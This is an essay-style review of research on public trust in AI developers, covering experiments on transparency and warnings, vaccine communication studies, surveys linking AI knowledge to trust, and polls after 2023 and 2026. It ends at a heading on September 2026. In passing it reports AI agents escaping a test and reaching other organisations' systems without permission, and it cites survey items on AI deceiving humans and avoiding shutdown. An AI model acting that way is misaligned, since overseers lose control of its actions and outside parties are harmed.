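*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) did measure trust in AI developers, although the developers were imaginary. It reports a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented descriptions. In February 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Singapore to grade 40 unnamed companies each. Every description listed five traits, each in a poor, middling or good version, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible companies. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27.

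Because the traits varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a company's grade. The table shows the increase in grade compared with the poor version of the same trait.

| Trait | Middling version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains selectively how its technology works: +0.87 | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Sees the benefits of its technology for society but ignores customer feedback: +0.69 | Sees the benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
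| Standards | Follows national industry standards: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large amount from public sources: +0.43 | Small amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in some complex settings: +0.12 | Works in many: +0.14 |

A company with the poor version of every trait received a grade of about 2.9. Switching to the most popular version of every trait would add 4.5 points. Full explanations account for 40% of that increase and benevolence for 34%. When participants chose between two companies that each had one good trait, they picked the company with full explanations 72% of the time. A company that both explained itself fully and used customer feedback gained 0.4 points more than the sum of the separate effects. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people trust a company's statements when its actions support them.

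The experiment does not show that AI companies should tell the public about the dangers of AI. "Transparency" here meant explaining how the technology works, and participants responded favorably to a company's willingness to explain without ever seeing an explanation. A real explanation might include the fact that nobody fully understands why the model behaves as it does, which could lower trust. The benevolent company was one that saw its technology's benefits for society, and no version of any company foresaw harm.

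The low value of reliability is also less surprising given that the term referred to the range of settings in which a product works, and a customer who wants help with her letters has little use for a wide range. People might care much more about whether a company can keep its models secure. Repeating a bare list of traits 40 times also draws attention to whatever changes from one list to the next, and participants could easily guess which answers sounded responsible. In ordinary life, people judge a company they have heard of, and the explanation it gives is only a small part of what they know about it.

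### Warnings about the product

Two studies from 2026 tested warnings about AI chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports a preregistered experiment with 500 Americans. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then read the same five sample conversations with a chatbot and rated 11 statements about trusting AI assistants for health information.

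On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who saw the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust by about 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks. Explaining how the risks arise, for example that a chatbot composes its answers from probabilities, seemed to lower trust by a further 0.21 standard deviations, but the effect was not statistically significant.

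The cards did not make people more confident that they could tell when to rely on a chatbot. After reading them, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, people who understood chatbots less well trusted them more, and the cards narrowed that gap. This fits a version of the knowledge account in which ignorance leads to too much trust rather than too little.

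The other study, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), used two experiments to test whether a warning protects people from an AI system that is trying to change their minds. In these experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Some participants first read a short paragraph saying that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This was a reduction of only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbot had not changed people's opinions much to begin with.

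Reading the warning did not clearly reduce people's trust in generative AI. People who read it rated their trust 0.8 points lower out of 100 than people who did not, and the true difference is probably between 2.4 points lower and 0.7 points higher. The study has not been peer reviewed, but its size makes a large loss of trust unlikely.

Several differences may explain why the cards lowered trust when the paragraph hardly did. The cards were longer, and participants had to rate each one and write down their thoughts. The cards also attributed bad answers to the chatbot itself, whereas the paragraph warned that someone could instruct a chatbot to manipulate people. A reader could take the paragraph's warning as a reason to be careful in political conversations without thinking worse of chatbots in general. Finally, Orchinik and Rand asked about trust after a conversation of at least three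 exchanges, which may have mattered more to participants than the warning did.

Both studies measured trust in AI systems, not in developers, though the distinction is a little blurred in the health experiment. One of its statements about AI assistants was "They are interested in my well-being, not just their own interests." Because this is an odd statement to make about a computer program, some participants may have answered with the company in mind. Agreement with the group of statements that included this one fell among people who read the cards, which hints that warnings about a product can damage its maker's reputation. But the researchers wrote the cards themselves, so the experiment could not detect any credit for honesty that a company might get by warning its own customers.

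### Accepting a vaccine and trusting the people who recommend it

Vaccine research offers closer evidence on how openness affects trust in a source. It also separates that trust from *acceptance*, the willingness to take or use a product, or to support building it. A patient might decline a vaccine because her doctor was frank about the side effects, yet trust her doctor more than before.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers called for "radical transparency", meaning that authorities should disclose everything known about the vaccines, including facts that might discourage people from getting vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*. They ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's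 *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An authority that hides bad news to protect a vaccination campaign may therefore lose trust without increasing vaccinations.

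The bad news made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the authorities. This is hard to reconcile with the associationist view, in which people base all their answers about a technology on one general feeling about it, because trust should then have fallen too. AI could be different from vaccines, but the experiment shows that people can think less of a product without losing trust in the person who describes its faults.

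Aarhus University quotes the claim that openness "ensures long-term trust". That may be true, but people's answers in an experiment are only indirect evidence of what they will think years later. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds some evidence from a survey of 763 people hesitant about the vaccine. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt important information had been missing, such as harms and uncertainties. These are people's own accounts of why they changed their minds, and someone who already disliked vaccines might blame poor communication because it sounds more reasonable.

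### Balanced information and persuasion

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues compared balanced texts with persuasive ones. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a message, adapted from the National Health Service website, that encouraged vaccination and simply described the vaccines as safe and effective. Another read a rewritten version that presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave figures for effectiveness and side effects, and described what was still uncertain. A third group read a lightly edited version of the original.

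The balanced message did not reduce trust in its producers. On a seven-point scale, people rated the producers' trustworthiness at 5.28 after the balanced message and 5.16 after the persuasive one, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. The data were about three times as probable if there was no real difference as if there was one. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ either.

The averages combine people who responded differently depending on their initial opinion of the vaccines. Those who doubted the vaccines found the balanced message and its producers more trustworthy, and it made them less angry. Those who were very favourable to vaccines, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive message slightly more trustworthy. One plausible reason is that the balanced message acknowledged the doubters' suspicions but complicated what the enthusiasts already believed.

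In a second experiment, on nuclear power, Kerr and colleagues again found that acceptance and trust did not go together. People rated the balanced message as more trustworthy than the persuasive one, but those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more strongly.

The balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways at once, so the experiments can't show which change mattered. A company that published its uncertainties but still told readers what to conclude might not get the same result. The messages also had no named source, so people were rating whoever they imagined had produced them. During a vaccination campaign, most British readers probably didn't think the source was a company trying to raise money.

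### Admitting uncertainty

Much of what AI developers have to disclose is uncertain, and experts often fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested this fear. In one version, participants read that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

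The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving no sign of uncertainty.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| In words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Both combined | +0.65 | −0.34 | −0.12 |

Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The small drop is reasonable, because a range shows that the number is uncertain. A vague statement of uncertainty in words lowered both kinds of trust more, perhaps because it didn't tell readers how wrong the number might be.

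The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019, where readers of an article about unemployment saw one of three versions of the rate. In the most informative version, the rate had risen to an estimated 3.9%, with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who saw this version noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. This is useful support for the online results because these people had chosen to read the article.

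AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* reports the finding to people who write about AI and advises them that it is fine to express uncertainty in numbers. This is good advice for some AI claims. If a developer tests a model's safeguards 1,000 times and they fail 20 times, the developer can report a failure rate of 2% with a range around it, and that range means the same as the one around the unemployment rate.

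The finding that ranges are harmless can't be assumed to hold for claims like Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present or past facts that better data could reduce, which they distinguish from uncertainty about the future. Hubinger's estimate is about the future, and he did not get it by taking a sample. If he gave a range, readers might reasonably wonder how he arrived at either end.

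Researchers also disagree about whether a listener's existing beliefs matter. In the experiment on migration figures, van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted to stated uncertainty in much the same way. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, instead hypothesized that people whose beliefs already match the evidence would trust it and its source less when it comes with uncertainty. That would resemble the pattern among vaccine enthusiasts. If this holds for AI, a developer that admits doubts about a danger could lose some trust among the people already most worried about it.

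### Applying this to a company with something to sell

The fear that people will punish any admission of bad news looks exaggerated. Stating uncertainty had only small effects on trust in the source, and balanced information did not reduce trust in its producers on average. Little about these results seems specific to vaccines or unemployment. With AI too, a warning is likely to affect acceptance and trust separately, so a company that loses customers after a candid warning may still have their trust.

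A candid AI company may not gain trust as the health authorities did. An authority that reports a vaccine's drawbacks is obviously not promoting the vaccine, because the drawbacks make it less attractive. A developer that admits its chatbot invents drug doses is in a similar position, because it gives customers a reason to leave. But a developer that announces its model can break into banks may also be telling investors how capable the model is, so listeners may not see the announcement as going against the company's interest. The vaccine findings therefore apply better to admissions that a product is faulty than to claims that it is dangerously powerful.

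Drug companies would be a closer comparison to AI developers than health authorities are. In a poll reported in *Encouraging Acceptance of Covid-19 Vaccines* (2021), 20% of respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in drug companies for information about coronavirus vaccines, compared with 46% for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An experiment that attributed the same list of side effects to the manufacturer and to the health agency would show whether people give a seller as much credit for candour as they give the agency.

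Low trust could help or hurt an AI company that is candid about risks. Kerr and colleagues found that balanced information helped most with sceptics, and many people are sceptical of AI companies. But the sceptics they studied doubted the vaccine, not the people describing it. Someone who already thinks an AI company is dishonest may see its candour as another sales technique.

Responsibility is another difference. People don't blame a statistician for a survey's margin of error, and a health agency did not design the vaccine whose side effects it reports. But when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, it was reporting its own failure. Earlier research by Johnson and Slovic, quoted by van der Bles and colleagues, found that merely stating uncertainty could make an agency seem honest without removing people's concerns about its competence. An AI company that discloses an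 accident gives people much stronger reason to doubt its competence.

A vaccine warning also helps people make their own decision, because they can weigh the side effects against the disease and refuse the vaccine. A person who learns that AI may cause a catastrophe can stop using a chatbot, but this will hardly affect her risk. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally work, and work better when they tell people how to respond to the danger. An AI company's warning usually leaves the main decision to the company, so listeners may judge the company more by what it does next than by how frank it was.

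## Surveys of whether people who know more about AI trust its developers more

An experiment can show how one warning affects people within minutes, but most of what people know about AI comes from years of using it, reading about it and hearing others talk about it. Researchers can use surveys to compare people who know different amounts and to test whether that knowledge predicts their opinions better than trust in institutions does. The knowledge account and the trust account differ on this last question.

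The results depend on how researchers measure knowledge. People who use AI often, or who say they know a lot about it, tend to think well of AI and the companies that build it. People who do well on a quiz about AI's abilities can be more worried and less willing to leave decisions to those companies. Most of the surveys asked about trust in AI systems or whether AI is good for society, and few asked directly about trust in developers.

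### Quiz scores, self-ratings and use

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) compares three measures of knowledge in one survey. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. A quiz listed 16 abilities, such as translating correctly or feeling genuine emotions, and people said whether AI already had each one, would have it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. Of those surveyed, 24% got at least 12 answers right and 15% got seven or fewer. People also rated their own knowledge, from none to expert, and said how often they used AI tools.

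Among high scorers on the quiz, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI. High scorers used AI about as often as other adults, but low scorers were more likely than average to have never used it.

The survey described two kinds of future system. Expert-level AI would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks without supervision, and superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work.

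| Opinion | High quiz score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Nobody should develop expert-level AI, or not until it is shown to be safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Companies should develop superhuman AI in the normal course of business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |

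Two questions came close to measuring trust in developers. When people were asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, low scorers' first choice was the technology companies building it. High scorers' first choice was international scientific organisations, followed by independent scientific organisations. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, low scorers trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. High scorers trusted university researchers most, and 26% of high scorers trusted nobody.

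Self-ratings gave the opposite result. Of the people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of AI, as did 39% of daily users and 39% of people with low quiz scores.

There were about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about seven points, far less than the 31-point gap on extinction. But 53% of high scorers had a college degree, compared with 22% of low scorers, and high scorers were also older. The published percentages do not adjust for these differences, so age or education may explain part of the gap.

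Low scorers were also less likely to accept the arguments in favour of AI, including the one about curing diseases. Many of them may have had no firm opinion, so their lower concern about extinction is weak evidence that they found the companies reassuring.

### What a quiz counts as knowledge

A more basic problem is that the quiz partly measures the belief in AI's dangers that it is supposed to help explain. Two of its 16 questions asked about deceiving humans and taking action to avoid being shut down, and Bryson Gillette counted "AI can already do this" as the right answer to both. Just under half of respondents gave that answer for deception, and fewer did for avoiding shutdown. These answers may well be correct, but they are also risk claims. Someone who got 11 of the other 14 questions right would score 13 and join the high group if she believed both claims, but would score 11 and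 stay in the moderate group if she doubted both. Regrouping respondents without those two questions would show how much of the gap remains.

A Taiwanese quiz had the opposite bias to the American one. Wen and Chen, in *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, report a February 2020 survey of 502 people that included a 16-point quiz. Respondents earned marks for knowing, for example, that machine learning is a form of AI and that AI is not limited to human-shaped robots, but also for denying that AI could control their minds or take over the world. Someone alarmed by stories of an AI takeover would lose a mark, while an alarmed person might gain two on the American quiz.

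Wen and Chen also asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI. People with higher quiz scores saw more benefits in AI and were more supportive of regulating it, while people who rated their own knowledge highly saw less risk. Wen and Chen suggest that some of the confident people had overestimated their knowledge and so underestimated the risks. That would also explain why the self-described experts in the American survey had views like those of low scorers. But some people may have good reason to be confident, such as a job that involves working with AI, and we can't distinguish them from overconfident people using either survey's data.

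The American and Taiwanese results are more similar than the quizzes used to get them. In both places, people with higher scores saw more benefits in AI and wanted more regulation of it. The results differ mainly on whether people who know more also worry more, but Wen and Chen did their survey almost three years before ChatGPT, when an informed person had less to worry about. Most of their participants also had university degrees, which left few less-educated people for comparison.

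Other research is just as divided on whether people who know more about AI worry more about it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites German studies by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. If worry simply depended on how much people knew, the results should be more consistent, unless the people in these studies had learned different things.

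### Why people who use AI may think better of its makers

Palm and colleagues measured experience by asking 1,330 Americans in May 2024 how often they used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT. These people appear to be the control group from the *Science Communication* experiment, because the number, month and questions match. Among people of similar education, income, gender and attitudes to science, those who had used such a tool scored 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI, and 0.26 points lower on concern about its possible effects. Education had no detectable link with concern.

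Bullock and colleagues asked people about their trust in AI developers and measured their exposure to AI by how often they used it and how often they came across news or stories about it. People with more exposure tended to have more trust in AI companies (a correlation of 0.41) and in AI systems (0.49), but they perceived only slightly less risk (about −0.11). Exposure and trust in companies share about 17% of their variation.

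Using AI can produce a link between knowledge and trust even if neither affects the other, so the link doesn't show that people trust the companies more as they learn about AI. Using a chatbot also teaches someone little about how its maker treats safety. Suppose that half of 1,000 people use AI, which gives some of them a better understanding of the technology and separately gives some of them a good opinion of the company, because the product is helpful. Among users, 60% know a lot and 60% trust developers. Among non-users, both figures are 20%. Knowledge and trust are unrelated within each group, but across all 1,000 people, those who know a lot are more likely to trust developers because a larger share of them are users.

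| | Know a lot and trust | Know a lot, don't trust | Know little but trust | Know little, don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 users | 180 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| 500 non-users | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Everyone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

In the whole population, half of the 400 people who know a lot about AI trust its developers, compared with a third of the 600 who know little. A survey would show a correlation of about 0.17 between knowledge and trust. But a course that taught everyone about AI without changing how much they used it would have no effect on trust.

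A researcher could detect this by comparing users only with other users. That works in the example because use comes first. In reality, people may also use AI because they already trust its makers or know a lot about it, and then comparing only users can itself mislead.

For example, suppose 400 people are split evenly among the four combinations of high or low knowledge and high or low trust, so knowledge and trust are unrelated. Suppose also that everyone who knows a lot about AI or trusts its developers uses it, and nobody else does. Half of the high-knowledge users trust the developers, but all of the low-knowledge users do, because trust was their only reason to start. A survey of users alone would therefore make knowledge seem to reduce trust. Wen and Chen surveyed only people who had already used some form of AI, so their results may contain a milder version of this distortion.

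Measuring the same people's knowledge, AI use and trust every few months would help more than adjusting for AI use in a single survey. Researchers could then see whether people's trust rose after they learned more, or whether people who already trusted the companies went on to learn more.

### Trust in other institutions

In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, trust in AI companies was more strongly correlated with trust in governments as part of the system around AI (0.68) than with exposure to AI (0.41). We would not expect so large a difference if people judged AI companies by what they know about AI. People with more exposure to AI also trusted governments more (a correlation of 0.42). Using a chatbot is unlikely to make people trust governments, so exposure may partly reflect a general readiness to trust, or enthusiasm for anything to do with AI.

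The three correlations are enough to estimate how closely exposure and trust in companies would be related among people who trust governments equally:

(0.41 − 0.68 × 0.42) ÷ √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.42²)) ≈ 0.19.

The link with exposure falls by more than half. Comparing people with equal exposure instead reduces the link between trust in governments and trust in companies only from 0.68 to 0.61. This favours the trust explanation, but the comparison is not quite fair, because people rated governments and companies in the same list on the same sliding scale. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers would appear to trust both.

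Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew Research Center telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020. Respondents said how much they trusted their government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders to do what was right, and whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Of those who chose an answer about AI, 65% said good. The share ranged from 43% in France to 85% in India.

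In Rice and Wu's analysis, trust predicted a favourable view of AI better than education did. Trust accounted for 1.3% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors, and education accounted for 0.4% (partial eta squared). Their coefficients imply that a person one standard deviation higher in trust was about 6 percentage points more likely to call AI good. For education, the difference was about 4 points.

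Trust is therefore only modestly more strongly linked than education with opinion of AI, and neither factor explains much. When Rice and Wu analysed each of the 20 economies separately, however, trust had a statistically significant link with opinion in 17, and education in only 11. In India, where opinion was most favourable, more educated people thought slightly worse of AI.

Education is a crude substitute for knowledge of AI, since a lawyer may know less about AI than a teenager who programs. The survey is therefore a better test of whether trust matters than of whether knowledge does. It also measured people's opinion of AI rather than of its developers, although of the five kinds of trust, trust in business leaders was most strongly linked to that opinion.

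Rice and Wu quote a 2023 survey by Gillespie and colleagues that bears more directly on trust in developers. Among more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, general trust in institutions, including commercial organisations, was strongly associated with confidence in those institutions to use and govern AI. This suggests that many people apply their existing opinion of companies in general to AI companies. If so, they will weigh information about a particular developer against an attitude that has little to do with AI.

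Trust in scientists may work in a similar way. Wen and Chen asked whether people agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public and should make the decisions about AI research. People who agreed more strongly saw more benefits in AI. In Taiwan, then, both knowledge and deference to experts were associated with a favourable view of AI, and the two accounts may each be partly right. The result is weaker evidence about trust in companies, because someone who respects scientists may still doubt an executive who employs them.

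### Trusting AI while seeing its risks

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) proposes the idea of *vigilant trust*, a willingness to engage with AI combined with continued attention to what could go wrong. A driver who trusts her car's automatic braking but keeps her eyes on the road has this attitude. The paper uses a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, interviewed at home between October 2024 and February 2025, to challenge the assumption in most theories of trust that people who trust a technology see less danger in it.

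The survey measured trust in automated technology, not in the companies that make it. It separated a general willingness to trust the technology from beliefs that it is competent, well-meaning and principled. People who held any of these attitudes more strongly saw more benefits in AI. The results for risk were less uniform, and the table gives the regression coefficients.

| Attitude or knowledge | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks |
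|---|---|---|
| General willingness to trust | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Belief that the technology is competent | 0.13 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Belief that it is well-meaning | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Belief that it is principled | 0.16 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Self-rated AI literacy | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Only the belief that the technology means well was associated with seeing less risk. Believing it was competent made no clear difference, perhaps because a highly capable system can do more harm as well as more good. If the same is true of developers, a company that convinces people of its skill will not reassure them unless they also think it cares about them.

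In the Chinese survey, people who rated their own AI literacy highly saw both more benefits and more risks, whereas in Taiwan people who thought they knew a lot saw less risk. The older version of the knowledge account predicts only that the Chinese respondents would see more benefits. A broader version, in which people who know more notice more benefits and more risks, also fits their seeing more risks.

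Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with almost any statement. The survey asked about benefits, risks, trust and literacy by having people rate how much they agreed with statements, so these people would score high on all four. The survey would then seem to show that trusting, knowledgeable people are alert to danger. This is a serious possibility because the trust questions included a reverse-scored item about being wary of automated systems, which should have matched the item about competence fairly well, but the correlation was only 0.13. The researchers concluded that wariness was a separate attitude and left the item out. They may be right, since a person can think a machine competent and still be wary of it, but habitual agreement would produce a low correlation too.

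The main analysis also covers only 6,617 of the 10,294 people, because the researchers excluded those who answered "do not know" to important questions. The people excluded probably knew little about AI, so the results may not apply to those public information is most meant to reach.

People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers suggest that people in China may notice a danger but assume the authorities have it under control, because the government leads AI regulation and many people trust it. People who believed the same of developers could accept a company's warnings without wanting anyone to stop the company. The survey did not test the researchers' explanation, and public trust in the authorities differs between countries.

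### Belief in risks and support for regulation

Bullock and colleagues tested how much distrust of AI companies and perceived risk each contribute to Americans' support for regulating AI. They asked people whether they supported slowing AI down through public campaigns and regulation, and whether they supported banning some advanced kinds, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows how much support differs, in standard deviations, when one attitude is one standard deviation higher and the others are equal.

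| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk predicts support for slowing down or banning AI far better than trust in companies does. Bullock and colleagues found that trust in companies had coefficients of −0.27 for slowing AI down and −0.11 for bans. When they controlled for perceived risk, the first fell by half and the second disappeared. Trusting the companies may lead people to see less danger and therefore oppose bans. It is equally possible that seeing less danger leads people both to oppose bans and to trust the companies more.

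In either case, people can support a ban without thinking badly of AI companies if they think AI is dangerous enough. Campaigners for stricter laws would therefore probably gain more by persuading people of a risk than by attacking a company's character. But this inference rests on a single 2023 survey and assumes that changing people's beliefs would change their support for regulation.

On its own, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI down. It predicted greater support only when the statistical model accounted for trust in companies and AI systems. People who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI systems, and those attitudes go with opposition to regulation. Among people who trust the companies equally, those who trust government more are more willing to let it act.

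### Values as a third explanation

Both knowledge and trust may follow from something more general. Someone who dislikes interference with business may think well of AI companies, read enthusiastic articles about them and reject new rules, all for the same reason. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, investigated this with a survey of 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They measured four cultural values:

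- *Individualism* is the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society.
- *Egalitarianism* is a preference for greater equality between groups.
- *Risk aversion* is a tendency to avoid risks in everyday life.
- *Techno-skepticism* is discomfort with new technology and cynicism about the people who develop it.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared two statistical models of people's attitudes to AI, one in which values had a direct influence and one in which they did not. The model with the direct influence fitted people's answers better. Both models accounted for age, gender, education, income and politics, so values help to explain attitudes to AI beyond these characteristics.

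But techno-skepticism is not clearly separate from trust in developers. One of the four questions used to measure it was whether new technologies are "more about making profits rather than making peoples’ lives better". Bullock and colleagues measured trust with a similar question, about whether developers put safety over profits. A person who thinks technology companies are greedy would count as a techno-skeptic in one survey and as distrustful in the other. The remaining values are better evidence for a third explanation because they are not about technology.

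O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed in their model that values shape opinions of AI and not the other way round, arguing that AI was not prominent enough in public debate to change people's values. That was reasonable in 2021, but today someone might agree with another survey item, "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", because of what she has heard about AI.

Palm and colleagues found in 2024 that general attitudes played a similar role. They asked people whether the innovators of Silicon Valley should have the freedom to innovate while planning for any side effects. Each additional point of agreement on the seven-point scale was associated with 0.38 points more support for developing AI. People who thought scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI were more concerned and somewhat less supportive. The question about Silicon Valley again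 partly measures trust in developers, since it would be unwise to give freedom to people you don't expect to plan for side effects.

After controlling for the other factors, Palm and colleagues found that neither Republicans nor Democrats differed clearly from other people in concern about AI or support for developing it. In Taiwan, Wen and Chen found that liberals saw less risk in AI than conservatives but did not see more benefit. The cultural explanation predicts that groups will divide over AI once it becomes a partisan issue, which had apparently not happened in the United States as of May 2024.

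### The gap between experts and the public

Expert opinion matters here if learning about AI brings people closer to it. Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did.

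If experts worry less about AI because they know more, a better informed public should become less worried too. But Brauner and colleagues also found that experts gave risks less weight relative to benefits than the public did when judging whether a scenario was good or bad. Two people may agree that an AI system will speed up court cases and will sometimes convict the innocent, yet disagree about whether that is acceptable. Facts alone can't settle such a disagreement, so part of the gap between experts and the public would probably remain even if the public knew everything the experts know.

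O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a similar gap when they surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On a five-point scale, the students supported the use of AI by 1.17 points more than the public did. However, they supported government regulation just as much as the public did, and careful management more. Knowing more about AI may have made the students more supportive of its use, or the two may only be correlated.

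The students differed from the public in more than training. They were younger, richer and less techno-skeptical, and 81% were men, compared with 49% of the public sample. People who distrust technology companies are also less likely to take a master's degree in computer science. To find out how much of the gap comes from learning, researchers would have to question students before and after the course and compare them with similar students who took a different one.

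The results also depend on who counts as an expert and which risks they consider. The experts in these two surveys mostly judged familiar or near-term uses, and only 12% of the Georgia Tech students worked directly in AI. Experts have been less positive about superintelligence. In a survey by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016 and cited by Brauner and colleagues, a third of AI experts thought its arrival would be bad or extremely bad.

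Neither survey asked experts whether they trusted AI developers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI experts, unlike the public, trusted scientific and international organisations more than their own government to develop and manage AI. The high scorers in Bryson Gillette's survey also ranked scientific organisations first. Knowledge of AI may therefore affect which institutions people want in charge more than it affects how much they trust institutions in general.

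## Public opinion before and after the warnings and incidents of 2023 to 2026

Polls taken before and after an event can show whether the public as a whole has changed its mind, whereas comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less cannot show whether anyone has. There are two obvious occasions to examine. In May 2023, AI executives warned Americans that their technology might cause human extinction. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that their AI agents had reached other organisations' computer systems without permission, and in September several chief executives called for a slowdown.

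Pollsters asked many questions after the warnings and incidents, but they had asked few of them in the same words beforehand. This is the main weakness of the evidence.

### The statements of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong, and he asked for government regulation. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and many academics signed it.

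Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the statement, and a majority agreed with it. It then studied why others disagreed. The most common reason was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more. A smaller group rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction. Someone could therefore believe the risk claim and still disagree with the statement because they wanted governments to deal with climate change first.

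Neither of these reasons concerns the people who signed the statement. That counts slightly against the trust account, under which we would expect complaints about the signatories. But the statement was about priorities, so it invited answers about priorities, and people often don't know what made a claim seem weak to them.

In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, three in four voters in both the Democratic and Republican parties believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% of all voters believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Most voters (72%) wanted to slow AI down, while 8% wanted to speed it up. The poll also found that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

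That last figure could reflect agreement with Altman as well as distrust of executives. He had just told senators that the government should regulate companies like his, so a voter who thought him honest and took his advice would have said that executives should not be left to regulate AI themselves.

The think tank had no poll from before May, so its results show what voters thought after the warnings but not whether the warnings changed their views. The survey by Bullock and colleagues might allow a better test. It ran from May to July 2023, so some people may have answered before the extinction statement and others after it. If early and late respondents were otherwise alike, comparing their answers would give an estimate of how those weeks of news affected perceived risk and trust in AI companies.

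### What Americans said in September 2026

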